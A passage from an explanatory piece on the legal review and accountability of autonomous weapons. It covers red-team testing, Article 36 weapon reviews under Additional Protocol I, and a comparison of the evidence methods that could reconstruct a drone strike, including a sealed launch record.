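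The ICRC gives the example of stickers that made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Armies can have a separate team attack the software before an enemy does, and the US Senate bill would require this, including under jamming. Engineers can then fix any weaknesses the team finds. A test that finds none depends on the team's methods and budget as well as on the weapon, and the army cannot turn that result into an error rate.

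### National reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when the state studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. During the negotiations of the 1970s, some governments proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The idea found little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, so each state reviews its own weapons.

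The reviewers first ask whether a treaty or custom bans or restricts that particular weapon. If not, they ask whether it can comply with general rules, such as the one against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes a robot vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well in other conditions. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use, so that commanders know when the test results apply.

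Reviewers examine a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Suppose a drone has one setting in which operators mark each target and another in which it selects targets itself. If the army says it expects operators to mark every target, the review may never consider the second setting.

Lawyers also disagree about when a modified weapon counts as new. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks only a material change requires another review, and that making a drone lighter to save fuel isn't one. Removing the need for human approval clearly is a material change. Retraining the classifier is a less clear case, because it may change the weapon's error rate without changing its function. A sensible rule would be to repeat the review whenever the earlier test results no longer apply.

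Buchan reads the duty as also covering programs such as Lavender, because they help to identify targets and so directly affect an army's offensive capability. But neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol. Both review new weapons anyway, though the United States regards this as policy and limits its reviews to weapons and weapon systems. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is a separate requirement.

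More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but in a 2019 count that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Others may do so quietly, and the figure may have risen since. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of seven European states, New Zealand and the United States, based on the governments' answers to a questionnaire.

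The information states publish about their weapons reviews is mostly procedural. Australia, for example, has issued a guide to how its reviews work. The reviews themselves are usually secret, so outsiders cannot see which conditions the reviewers set or how many trials they relied on. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices. That would help a state that wants to start reviewing weapons, but it would not let anyone check a particular approval.

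### Evidence about one strike

If a drone destroyed a farmer's lorry, an investigator would want to know what the drone could do, what soldiers had set it to do, and what the officer who launched it knew. The investigator would need different methods to answer these questions.

| Method | What the weapon could do | What soldiers had set it to do | What a human knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of hardware | Only its sensors, computer and radio | No evidence | No evidence |
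| Testing | Its error rate in the tested conditions | No evidence | Only if the officer read the results |
| Article 36 review | Its lawful uses, as the reviewers saw them | Only the conditions they imposed | The warnings they gave to commanders |
| Wreckage | Often, if the code is readable | Sometimes, if the settings survive | No evidence |
| Sealed record of the attack | Little | Whether a human command came first | What was on the operator's screen |

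Gubrud and Altmann designed their record for a treaty that requires a human to select every target. The text that government experts adopted in Geneva in 2026 may let a human set limits beforehand and leave the selection to the weapon. There would then be no selection command to record, but an army could seal a file at launch containing the search area, the time limit, the target profile, a hash of the software, the latest surveillance and the test results that the officer had seen.

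Such a file would stay in the control station when the drone exploded, and it would show whether the officer had been told that farmers used the road. It would not show what the drone detected before it hit the lorry.
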